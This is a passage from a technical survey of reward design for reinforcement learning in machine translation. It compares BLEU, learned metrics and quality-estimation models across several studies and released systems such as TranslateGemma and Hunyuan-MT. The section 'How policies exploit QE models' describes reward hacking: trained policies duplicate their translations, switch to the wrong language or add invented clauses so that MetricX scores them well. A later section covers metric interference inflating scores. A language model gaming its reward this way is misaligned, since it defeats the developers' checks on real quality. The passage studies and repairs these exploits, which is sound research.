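Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about BLEU in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*. They wanted to teach a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model Tibetan without damaging its Chinese. They fine-tuned it briefly on 5,000 Tibetan-Chinese sentence pairs, then trained it with GRPO on about 90,000 more.

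Their main reward uses an encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector, with similar vectors for sentences of similar meaning. They trained the encoder on Chinese-Tibetan pairs and then froze it. The cosine similarity *s* between the vectors of the output and the reference becomes the reward

$$R_{\text{sim}}=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\Big),$$

where the threshold *τ* is roughly the level the model reaches after the first fine-tuning. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a similarity of 0.75 earns 0.5, and anything below 0.5 earns nothing. A further reward of 0 or 1 checks that the output doesn't mix the two languages. The encoder needs this check because it handles both languages and can score mixed text highly.

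Zhang and colleagues then varied the reward and kept everything else fixed:

| Reward | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.5593 |
| Similarity and language check | 0.7164 |
| BLEU and language check | 0.6375 |
| BLEU, similarity and language check | 0.6175 |
| BLEU and similarity | 0.2312 |

They conclude that BLEU ties the policy to the reference's wording and limits its search for other ways to express the meaning. But this comparison measures only embedding similarity, the same kind of score as the winning reward, and the paper names no separate encoder for evaluation. A policy trained on similarity alone should therefore score highest even if its translations are no better.

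Two other results are harder to explain. Adding the similarity reward to BLEU and the language check lowered similarity from 0.6375 to 0.6175. If the reward and the measure are the same, this should have raised it. The difference is small enough to be noise, but in that case the table gives no evidence about the effect of adding similarity to BLEU. Without the language check, similarity fell to less than half its starting value, although the policy was being trained to increase it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to mixed-language output, but the encoder supposedly scores such output too highly. Either the training run collapsed in some other way or the evaluation used a different encoder.

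In its main comparison, the study uses an outside judge, GPT-5.2, to evaluate the policy trained on similarity against ordinary fine-tuning on all the data.

| Task and training | Overlap with the reference | Similarity | Preferred by GPT-5.2 | Chinese reading test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, fine-tuning | 0.6006 (BLEU) | 0.8282 | 59.2% | 41.82 |
| Translation, GRPO | 0.4519 (BLEU) | 0.7164 | 33.5% | 46.97 |
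| Headlines, fine-tuning | 0.3095 (ROUGE-L) | 0.6499 | 35.1% | 44.20 |
| Headlines, GRPO | 0.2530 (ROUGE-L) | 0.6404 | 51.2% | 45.10 |

For translation, GPT-5.2 rated the model whose wording was closer to the references higher, which counts against the idea that surface imitation was the problem. For Tibetan headlines, where many answers are acceptable, it preferred the policy with less overlap. GRPO's clearest benefit was preserving the model's Chinese, with a reading score 5 points higher after the translation training. None of these runs used BLEU as a reward, though, so they don't show how it would have affected the judge's verdict or the model's Chinese.

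### Where the three studies differ

| Study | Languages | Signal combined with BLEU | Uses a reference? | Judge outside the reward | Effect of adding BLEU to that signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | English, Chinese | COMETKiwi | No | XCOMET | BLEU much higher, XCOMET usually lower |
| Ye and colleagues | German, English, Chinese | COMET | Yes | COMETKiwi | BLEU rises instead of falling |
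| Zhang and colleagues | Tibetan, Chinese | Embedding similarity | Yes | None in the ablation | Similarity lower |

The three studies differ more in their conclusions than in their results. Adding BLEU to the reward raised BLEU scores in both studies that report them, and usually lowered the learned score in the studies by Feng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues. Ye and colleagues use BLEU to check the learned metric, while Zhang and colleagues use the learned score to check BLEU. Human comparisons of policies trained with different rewards could settle which metric is right in each case, but none of the three studies reports any.

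Zhang and colleagues' similarity reward raised BLEU from 0.395 to 0.452 even though BLEU was not part of the reward, because moving closer to the reference's meaning often means using more of its words. COMETKiwi, a QE model, doesn't use the reference, so it doesn't push the policy towards the reference's wording in this way. Adding a reference-based signal therefore helps less when the policy already trains on similarity than when it trains on a QE model.

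The language and the training data may also matter. Neither Chinese nor Tibetan puts spaces between words, so BLEU depends on how the software splits the text. The Tibetan data consists largely of image descriptions, which allow many wordings, while *MT-R1-Zero* trained on text from the annual translation competitions. But the studies differ in so many other ways that nobody can attribute the outcome to any one of these factors.

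### How policies exploit QE models

Most of the world's languages have few reference translations, so a developer who wants to use reinforcement learning has to rely on a QE model. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (2024) used QE scores as rewards and needed hand-written rules to penalise bad translations that scored well. References don't fully protect a learned metric from this problem. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) found texts that BLEURT, a reference-based metric, scored highly whatever the source was.

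Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, give the most detailed account of how the exploits arise. They used MetricX in its reference-free mode, where scores run from −25 to 0. One of their examples is an English sentence about the safety of gymnasts, with a request for a Chinese translation. Four faulty outputs all scored between −3.1 and −2.0:

- a Chinese translation followed by a second copy of itself
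- a translation into Korean
- a paraphrase in English
- a Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes concentrating on training and competition

The invented clause got the best score of the four, −2.05. MetricX deducts about one point for a minor error, so it penalized each of these failures like two or three minor errors.

The duplicated translation works because MetricX's developers trained it with the source, the translation and sometimes a reference joined into a single input. If the policy writes its translation twice, the second copy sits where a reference would, and the first matches it perfectly. A half-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to do this in every output, but the two eight-billion-parameter models that Liu and colleagues trained did not.

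The larger models learned the language exploit instead. Before training, 7.7% of the outputs of LLaMAX, an open model for about a hundred languages, were in the wrong language. If these were distributed at random, 47% of groups of eight outputs would contain at least one. MetricX gives a nearly perfect score to a copy of the source, so GRPO would reinforce any copy over actual attempts at translation in the same group. After training on MetricX alone, 92% of the outputs were in the wrong language.

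This also helps explain why *MT-R1-Zero* could train on COMETKiwi without obvious collapse. A Qwen model asked for Chinese or English seldom answers in another language, so GRPO has few such outputs to reinforce. A policy that is weaker in the target language produces this exploit more often, and developers most need a QE model for languages in which the policy is weak.

### Repairing a QE reward with simpler checks

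Liu and colleagues' method, WALAR, adds two checks to MetricX. A language identifier detects the language of the output, with help from a tool that finds passages in other languages. If the language is wrong, the reward is −25, the lowest score that a translation in the right language could get. Using this minimum avoids the arbitrary zero point that makes preference rewards hard to gate.

The other check looks for omissions and additions. A multilingual encoder produces a vector for each token of the source and the translation, and the method counts the pairs *a* that are similar in both directions. With *m* tokens in the source and *n* in the translation, precision is *a*/*n* and recall is *a*/*m*. Their harmonic mean simplifies to

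$$F_1=\frac{2a}{m+n}.$$

Suppose a source of ten tokens has a ten-token translation with nine matching pairs. The score is 0.90. Inventing five more tokens lowers it to 18/25, or 0.72. Leaving out four tokens, including the unmatched one, gives 12/16, or 0.75. The full reward for a translation in the right language is

$$R=\text{MetricX}+\alpha F_1,\qquad \alpha=20,$$

so the invented tokens cost 3.6 points and the omission costs 3.0, which equals three minor errors on the MetricX scale.

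The *F*₁ score penalises additions and omissions, as BLEU does when there is a reference. WALAR instead compares the translation with the source and accepts words with similar meanings, not only identical ones. Unlike BLEU, the score ignores word order. It also creates its own exploit, because a source word copied into the translation matches itself perfectly, which rewards the policy for mixing languages. Liu and colleagues therefore remove passages in other languages before computing the score.

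They trained LLaMAX with and without these checks, on text in 22 source languages with no translations. The table shows average results for translation from seven test languages into all the others. spBLEU is BLEU computed on word fragments from a tokenizer shared by all languages. Outputs in the wrong language got the lowest possible XCOMET score.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | XCOMET |
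|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.7% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX, language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check, word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |
| Human references | 0% | 62 | – | – |

The language check solves the largest problem but leaves the translations too long, and spBLEU ends up below its starting value. Adding word alignment brings their length close to that of the references and raises spBLEU by 5.7 points. Liu and colleagues state that the full reward is best on both metrics, but in their results its XCOMET score is 0.6 points lower than with the language check alone. The surplus text hardly affects XCOMET, even though they computed it with the references. Without spBLEU, they might have concluded that word alignment was useless.

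The choice of *α* raises the same question of which metric to trust. These are averages on a validation set:

| *α* | spBLEU | MetricX | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | −4.38 | 73.58 |
| 5 | 18.32 | −4.82 | 73.99 |
| 10 | 19.21 | −5.17 | 73.44 |
| 15 | 19.55 | −5.15 | 72.85 |
| 20 | 19.71 | −5.27 | 72.53 |
| 25 | 16.66 | −5.35 | 71.09 |

Liu and colleagues chose 20 because it has the highest spBLEU, arguing that a fixed formula is more reliable for rare languages and that training may inflate the learned metrics. Yet most of the improvement comes from going from 0 to 5, which adds 5.4 spBLEU points and slightly raises XCOMET. Going from 5 to 20 adds another 1.4 spBLEU points but lowers XCOMET by 1.5. The sharp drop at 25 leaves little margin for error at 20 and suggests that the policy had begun optimizing for word matches in ways that hurt the translation.

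Across all 1,414 translation directions, the full method raised LLaMAX's spBLEU from 17.3 to 19.5 and its XCOMET score from 65.0 to 71.3. The average rating from Gemini 3 Flash, which was not part of the reward and judged translations against a reference, rose from 57 to 67 out of 100. People preferred the new model to the old one in 42% of comparisons for Azerbaijani to Portuguese, with 34% ties, and in 51% for English to Kannada, with 39% ties. These judgements make it unlikely that the policy had only learned to exploit new flaws in MetricX.

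Liu and colleagues used the same reward without reinforcement learning. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned LLaMAX on the selected translations. The resulting model scored 18.8 spBLEU and 67.3 on XCOMET, achieving about 70% of GRPO's spBLEU gain but little more than a third of its XCOMET gain. GRPO's advantage may be larger on XCOMET partly because it optimises a related metric more strongly.

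The other starting models improved less, Qwen3-8B by half an spBLEU point and the four-billion-parameter TranslateGemma by one. NLLB, a dedicated translation network with only 1.3 billion parameters, scored 24.3 on spBLEU, well above all three trained models, though its XCOMET score was level with LLaMAX's. A good reward can bring out more of what a model learned in pretraining, but it doesn't replace training on translated text where that exists.

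WALAR also used references, although the policy never trained on them. Liu and colleagues used spBLEU to set *α* and to choose which language pairs to train on, keeping those where the starting model scored between 1 and 20. A developer can do this with a small set of translated sentences per language, which requires far fewer translations than providing a reference for every training prompt. Skipping the selection of language pairs lowered spBLEU by less than half a point.

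### Trade-offs

References become less useful as policies improve, and the best systems Kim and colleagues studied already produced better outputs than the references. A developer could reduce BLEU's weight as the policy approaches the quality of its references, but none of these experiments tested this.

BLEU takes almost no compute, while COMETKiwi and MetricX run a large network on every sample. But the policy has to generate those samples under any reward, so the relative difference in total compute is smaller.

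| | BLEU or chrF | Learned metric with a reference | QE model | BLEU plus a QE model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References needed | For every prompt | For every prompt | None for training, a small set for checking | For every prompt |
| Ceiling | The reference's wording | Partly the reference, partly the network's judgement | The network's judgement | The QE score can reward improvements on the reference, but BLEU resists them |
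| Tolerance of paraphrase | Low | High | High | Moderate |
| Language coverage | Any language with references; BLEU also needs a suitable way to split the text | Languages the network has learned, with references | Languages the network has learned | Languages that meet both conditions |
| Cost of scoring | Very low | One network pass per sample | One network pass per sample | About the same as the QE model |
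| Known or likely exploits | Literal wording; a wrong word in an otherwise matching sentence | Vague paraphrase, copied source words, mixed languages | Wrong language, copied source, additions, omissions, duplicated translations | Fluent errors that keep most of the reference's words |

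## Released systems and what human evaluation shows

The experiments described so far were mostly designed to find out what a reward does, so they used small policies and one to three quality signals. Companies that release translation models combine more signals, and some have published their mixtures along with ratings from human annotators. Most of the controlled experiments lack such ratings.

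### TranslateGemma's five rewards

Google released TranslateGemma in January 2026 as open models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), Finkelstein, Caswell and colleagues describe fine-tuning Google's general-purpose Gemma 3 models on a large set of translations, then applying reinforcement learning on mostly the same data. Much of that data was synthetic. For each source text, Gemini 2.5 Flash generated 128 translations, and a reference-free version of MetricX selected the best.

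The reinforcement learning used five rewards:

| Reward | What it measures | Scores | Uses a reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE | Predicted error score | The whole translation | No |
| AutoMQM | Errors and their severity, marked by a Gemma 3 model fine-tuned on human error annotations | Individual tokens | No |
| chrF | Character overlap | The whole translation | Yes, a synthetic one |
| Naturalness judge | Passages that a native speaker wouldn't write | Individual tokens | No |
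| General reward model | Quality across many tasks, including reasoning and following instructions | The whole translation | No |

Finkelstein and colleagues doubled the chrF score to put it on roughly the same scale as the other rewards. Rewards with similar ranges can still differ in influence, and the paper doesn't report how widely each reward's scores vary among translations of the same source.

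The rewards also overlap more than the table suggests. MetricX was used to choose the synthetic references, so the chrF reward pushes the policy towards texts that MetricX already scores highly. The naturalness judge is a prompted copy of the model that reinforcement learning started from, so it may miss unnatural phrases that the policy tends to write.

Two of the rewards apply to individual tokens, which standard GRPO can't use because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. TranslateGemma's training adds the two levels together and then normalises over the whole batch:

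$$A_t=\frac{\big(A^{\text{seq}}+A^{\text{tok}}_t\big)-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}}.$$

Suppose "the cat sat on the hat" is slightly better overall than the other attempts, with a sequence-level advantage of 0.2, but AutoMQM marks "hat" as an error with a reward of −1. The sum is 0.2 for each of the five correct words and −0.8 for "hat". If the batch has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, normalizing gives 0.6 and −1.4. The update then reinforces the five correct words and discourages only "hat".

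### What the scores and the annotators found

All three model sizes improved on both metrics on WMT24++, a test set with translations from English into 55 languages and regional varieties. Lower MetricX scores are better.

| Size | MetricX: Gemma 3 | MetricX: TranslateGemma | COMET: Gemma 3 | COMET: TranslateGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 4.04 | 3.09 | 83.1 | 84.4 |
| 12 billion | 4.86 | 3.60 | 81.6 | 83.5 |
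| 4 billion | 6.97 | 5.32 | 77.2 | 80.1 |

The MetricX gains are hard to interpret because MetricX was used to select the synthetic training data, to provide one of the rewards and to measure the result. Using a reference for the final measurement doesn't make it independent, because a single network has produced MetricX scores both with and without a reference since the 2024 version (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025, *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*). The COMET results are better evidence because COMET wasn't one of the rewards.

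Professional translators also marked errors in translations of news, social media posts and fiction from the 2025 translation competition, across ten language pairs. For each document, the same person rated every system's translation. Lower scores are again better.

| Language pair | Gemma 3, 27 billion | TranslateGemma, 27 billion | TranslateGemma, 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
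| English to German | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| English to Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English to Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English to Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| English to Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| English to Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 | 15.8 |
| Czech to German | 10.2 | 10.3 | 11.4 |
| Japanese to English | 11.6 | 13.4 | 15.7 |

The largest TranslateGemma model beat Gemma 3 in seven language pairs, by 0.7 to 1.7 points, and scored about the same in the two pairs into German. It did worse from Japanese to English, which Finkelstein and colleagues attribute to mistranslated names. Other kinds of error became less common.

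The rewards may have done little to prevent wrong names. Kim and colleagues found that MetricX often fails to detect swapped names, although their test put the wrong names in the reference and the test data may be faulty. One wrong name in a long passage removes only a few of the character matches that chrF counts. But the wrong names could also have come from fine-tuning on Gemini's translations.

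The metric and human scores conflict more for the 12-billion-parameter TranslateGemma. The paper highlights that this model surpasses the larger Gemma 3 on WMT24++, and it has the better MetricX score for all seven of the language pairs above that start from English. The annotators preferred it only for Italian and, by a tenth of a point, Marathi. They scored the two models equally for Swahili and preferred Gemma 3 for the other four. For Serbian, TranslateGemma has a MetricX score of 2.68 against Gemma 3's 3.75, where lower is better, but the annotators scored it 15.8 against Gemma 3's 10.4, where lower is also better.

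This suggests that training on MetricX made the smaller model look better than it was, but there are other explanations. The annotators worked on different and harder texts, in passages of up to 12 sentences, where a small model may struggle more. MetricX might also overrate small models in general. Ratings of the original 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 would help distinguish these explanations, but the evaluation didn't include it.

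A test of translating text inside images, which neither training stage covered, produced a similar conflict between metrics. For the 12-billion-parameter model, MetricX improved from 2.33 to 2.08 while COMET fell from 74.9 to 72.8. The other two sizes improved on both metrics. The test had only 264 images, so the drop in COMET could be specific to this set.

### Tencent's mixtures

The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), by Zheng, Li and colleagues at Tencent, describes a seven-billion-parameter model for 33 languages. Its GRPO reward relies more on references than TranslateGemma's. The reward includes XCOMET and a quality score from DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a judge.

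A third part compares only the important terms. Software aligns the words of the source and the translation, picks out key terms, and calculates what fraction of them the translation shares with the reference. If the key terms of the cat sentence are "cat" and "mat", "a cat was sitting on the mat" scores 1 and "the cat sat on the hat" scores 0.5. BLEU ranks these two sentences in the opposite order. Provided the software picks the right terms, this method penalises some wrong words without penalising every change in phrasing.

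The last part is a penalty for repetition. Zheng and colleagues noticed that models tended to repeat themselves late in training, which could make training collapse. This evidence from a released system suggests that a mixture of quality scores can still need a simple rule against a specific failure. They don't report the weights of the four parts.

The *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a different reward for the next version. A language model scores each translation for accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural appropriateness, and training combines these scores into a single reward. The stated reason is that separate scores give more detailed guidance than one overall score. The change does not necessarily mean that XCOMET or the term reward had failed.

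Zheng and colleagues evaluated Hunyuan-MT with XCOMET, one of its training rewards, and COMETKiwi, which they had used to filter its training data. On WMT24++, its XCOMET score was 0.859, well above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.825 and DeepSeek-V3's 0.811. In the company's own human evaluation of Chinese-English translation, on a scale from 0 to 4, Hunyuan-MT came last of the three with 3.189, behind Gemini at 3.223 and DeepSeek-V3 at 3.219. These differences are tiny, and the two tests covered different languages. The human ratings therefore support the claim that a small model came close to much larger ones, but they don't reproduce its lead on XCOMET.

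The two metrics also conflict on translation between Mandarin and four minority languages: Tibetan, Mongolian, Uyghur and Kazakh. The paper emphasises that Hunyuan-MT scores higher than every outside system on XCOMET, the metric that had served as a reward, with 0.608 against Gemini's 0.581. On COMETKiwi, however, it scores 0.416 against Gemini's 0.542, and ten of the 17 outside systems do better. Both metrics may be unreliable for languages with so little training data, so only human ratings could settle which systems translate them better.

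These releases show that developers can train capable models on mixed rewards in dozens of languages, but not which reward caused which improvement. TranslateGemma's results compare the finished models with Gemma 3, so they also include the effect of 200,000 steps of fine-tuning. Its appendices include no run with any of the five rewards removed. Hunyuan-MT's ablation study covers only pretraining. Companies also tend to publish the recipes that worked, so outsiders don't know how many similar mixtures failed.

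### Metric interference

Once developers have used a metric to build a system, its scores for that system stop being a fair measure of quality. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. Normally, a metric *M* scores a translation *h*(*x*) that was produced without it. Under interference, the translation itself depends on the metric:

$$\hat q = M\big(x,\;h(x;M),\;r\big),$$

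where *x* is the source and *r* the reference. The dependence can be direct, when the metric chooses among finished translations, or indirect, when it influences the model's parameters through data selection or training. A metric used as a reward interferes indirectly, which is why the average score that Feng and colleagues use favours their mixed reward.

Pombal and colleagues tested the direct kind with minimum Bayes risk decoding. A model writes several translations of one source, here 20, and a metric scores each against the others as if they were references. The system outputs the translation with the best average. They applied this method to Tower-v2, a translation model with seven billion parameters, on English to Chinese:

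| Metric that chose the translation | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |
| BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 | 1.43 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

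Choosing by COMET raised COMET by 1.2 points and lowered chrF by 3.5. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a COMET gain of this size would normally mean people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time, but they consider that an overestimate here. COMETKiwi and MetricX scores also improved, but both are learned metrics with training data similar to COMET's and may have similar biases.

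Interference had little effect on the word-overlap metrics. Choosing translations by BLEU even lowered the BLEU score slightly, because a translation that resembles the other 19 candidates doesn't necessarily resemble the real reference. In reinforcement learning, a BLEU reward compares the policy's outputs with references from the training data, so it could inflate BLEU much more.

When Pombal and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of segments. When they instead used COMET to choose among the smaller model's translations, the two metrics moved in opposite directions on about a third of segments, mostly with COMET rising and chrF falling. They found a similar distortion between COMET and human scores.

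The same problem occurs when a language model replaces the metric as the judge. In the Chinese-to-English test, choosing translations with the judge Prometheus 2 raised that judge's score from 3.54 to 4.06 on its five-point scale, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8. A reward like HY-MT1.5's therefore needs independent evaluation as much as one based on XCOMET does.

An improvement can be real despite interference. Pombal and colleagues also trained models on data selected by different metrics. Each model did best on the metric that had selected its data, but most metrics scored all of them above a model trained on random data. Selection by COMETKiwi, for example, raised BLEU from 21.7 to 26.2. It was much harder to tell which selection metric was best, and a developer comparing rewards has the same difficulty. These experiments didn't include reinforcement learning, though, and Pombal and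 colleagues expect indirect interference to be weaker than direct interference.

### Automatic and human rankings in the annual competitions

The annual WMT translation competitions are the clearest check on released systems, because the organisers test every entry on new texts and pay for human ratings. In 2024, a version of Tower-v2 that used COMET to choose its translations ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not in all 11 by human evaluation.

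Something similar happened in 2025. When the organisers released the automatic scores in August, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the scores might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their translations. The Hunyuan-MT paper then announced that its entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, had come first in 30 of 31 language pairs. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the entry did come first by automatic scores in all but one pair, but that human evaluators rated it considerably lower than the best systems.

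Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with the human evaluators, in 14 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best system in the category that restricts model size and training data, where it reached the top group in ten pairs. The competition results can't show how much of its lead in automatic scores came from the reward, because the entry may have differed from the released model and methods applied after training can also raise those scores. For instance, Tencent's second released model merges six candidate translations into one, and its reward also included XCOMET.

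The 2025 results also confirm that references are losing their advantage. Human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs.

### Remedies

The usual remedy for interference is to evaluate with a different metric. To see whether this works, Pombal and colleagues used the 2024 competition data to compare the Tower-v2 entry with its rivals. They measured how closely each metric's verdicts matched people's, averaging over pairs of systems

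$$1-\lvert p^{\text{human}}-p^{\text{metric}}\rvert,$$

where each *p* comes from a statistical test of whether one system is better than the other. If people clearly favour one system (*p* = 0.02) and the metric clearly favours the other (*p* = 0.98), the pair scores 0.04. A metric that called every pair a tie (*p* = 0.5) would always score at least 0.5.

| Metric | All rivals | Strong rivals only |
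|---|---|---|
| COMET, which chose the translations | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| Corrected COMET | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Other learned metrics were no better than COMET. chrF, which was not used to choose the translations, was far worse, and when the competing systems were strong, it did worse than calling every pair a tie. This weakens the case for using a word-overlap score to check a policy trained on a learned metric, as Ye and colleagues did with BLEU, though such a score can still reveal a collapse.

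The last row shows MINTADJUST, Pombal and colleagues' own correction. It learns to predict COMET scores from other metrics on translations that COMET didn't influence, then replaces the affected system's COMET scores with these predictions. It makes no visible difference across all rivals and improves the result by only 0.007 against the strong ones, where there are only 32 comparisons. A version that uses only reference-based metrics and learns from all the other systems reached 0.866 across all rivals. But it was the best of 18 versions tested on the same human ratings, so it might do less well on new data.

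A more practical approach is to use different metrics for optimization and evaluation. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses COMETKiwi only to choose translations, then evaluates them with five other reference-based metrics and, for English to Japanese, human ratings. For reinforcement learning, a developer would have to keep the evaluation metric out of both data selection and the reward. Neither TranslateGemma's use of MetricX nor Hunyuan-MT's use of COMETKiwi meets this requirement.

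The AI company Cohere no longer relies on XCOMET and MetricX to evaluate its translation model because, according to *North Small Translate* (2026), these metrics no longer correlate well with human judgement. Cohere instead uses GPT-5.6 Sol to score adequacy and fluency without a reference translation. The test texts come from the 2026 WMT competition and appeared after the model was finished, so they can't have influenced its training, but GPT-5.6 Sol's scores can still be biased.

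WMT's human evaluation is changing too. In 2024 and 2025, annotators for most language pairs marked the errors in each translation and then scored it from 0 to 100. According to *Pterodactyl* (2026), a paper on an automatic evaluation system, the 2026 competition is the first to use a contrastive version of this method, and the effect on the results isn't yet known. Until it is, a developer can't safely compare a model's 2026 ratings with an earlier model's 2025 ratings.
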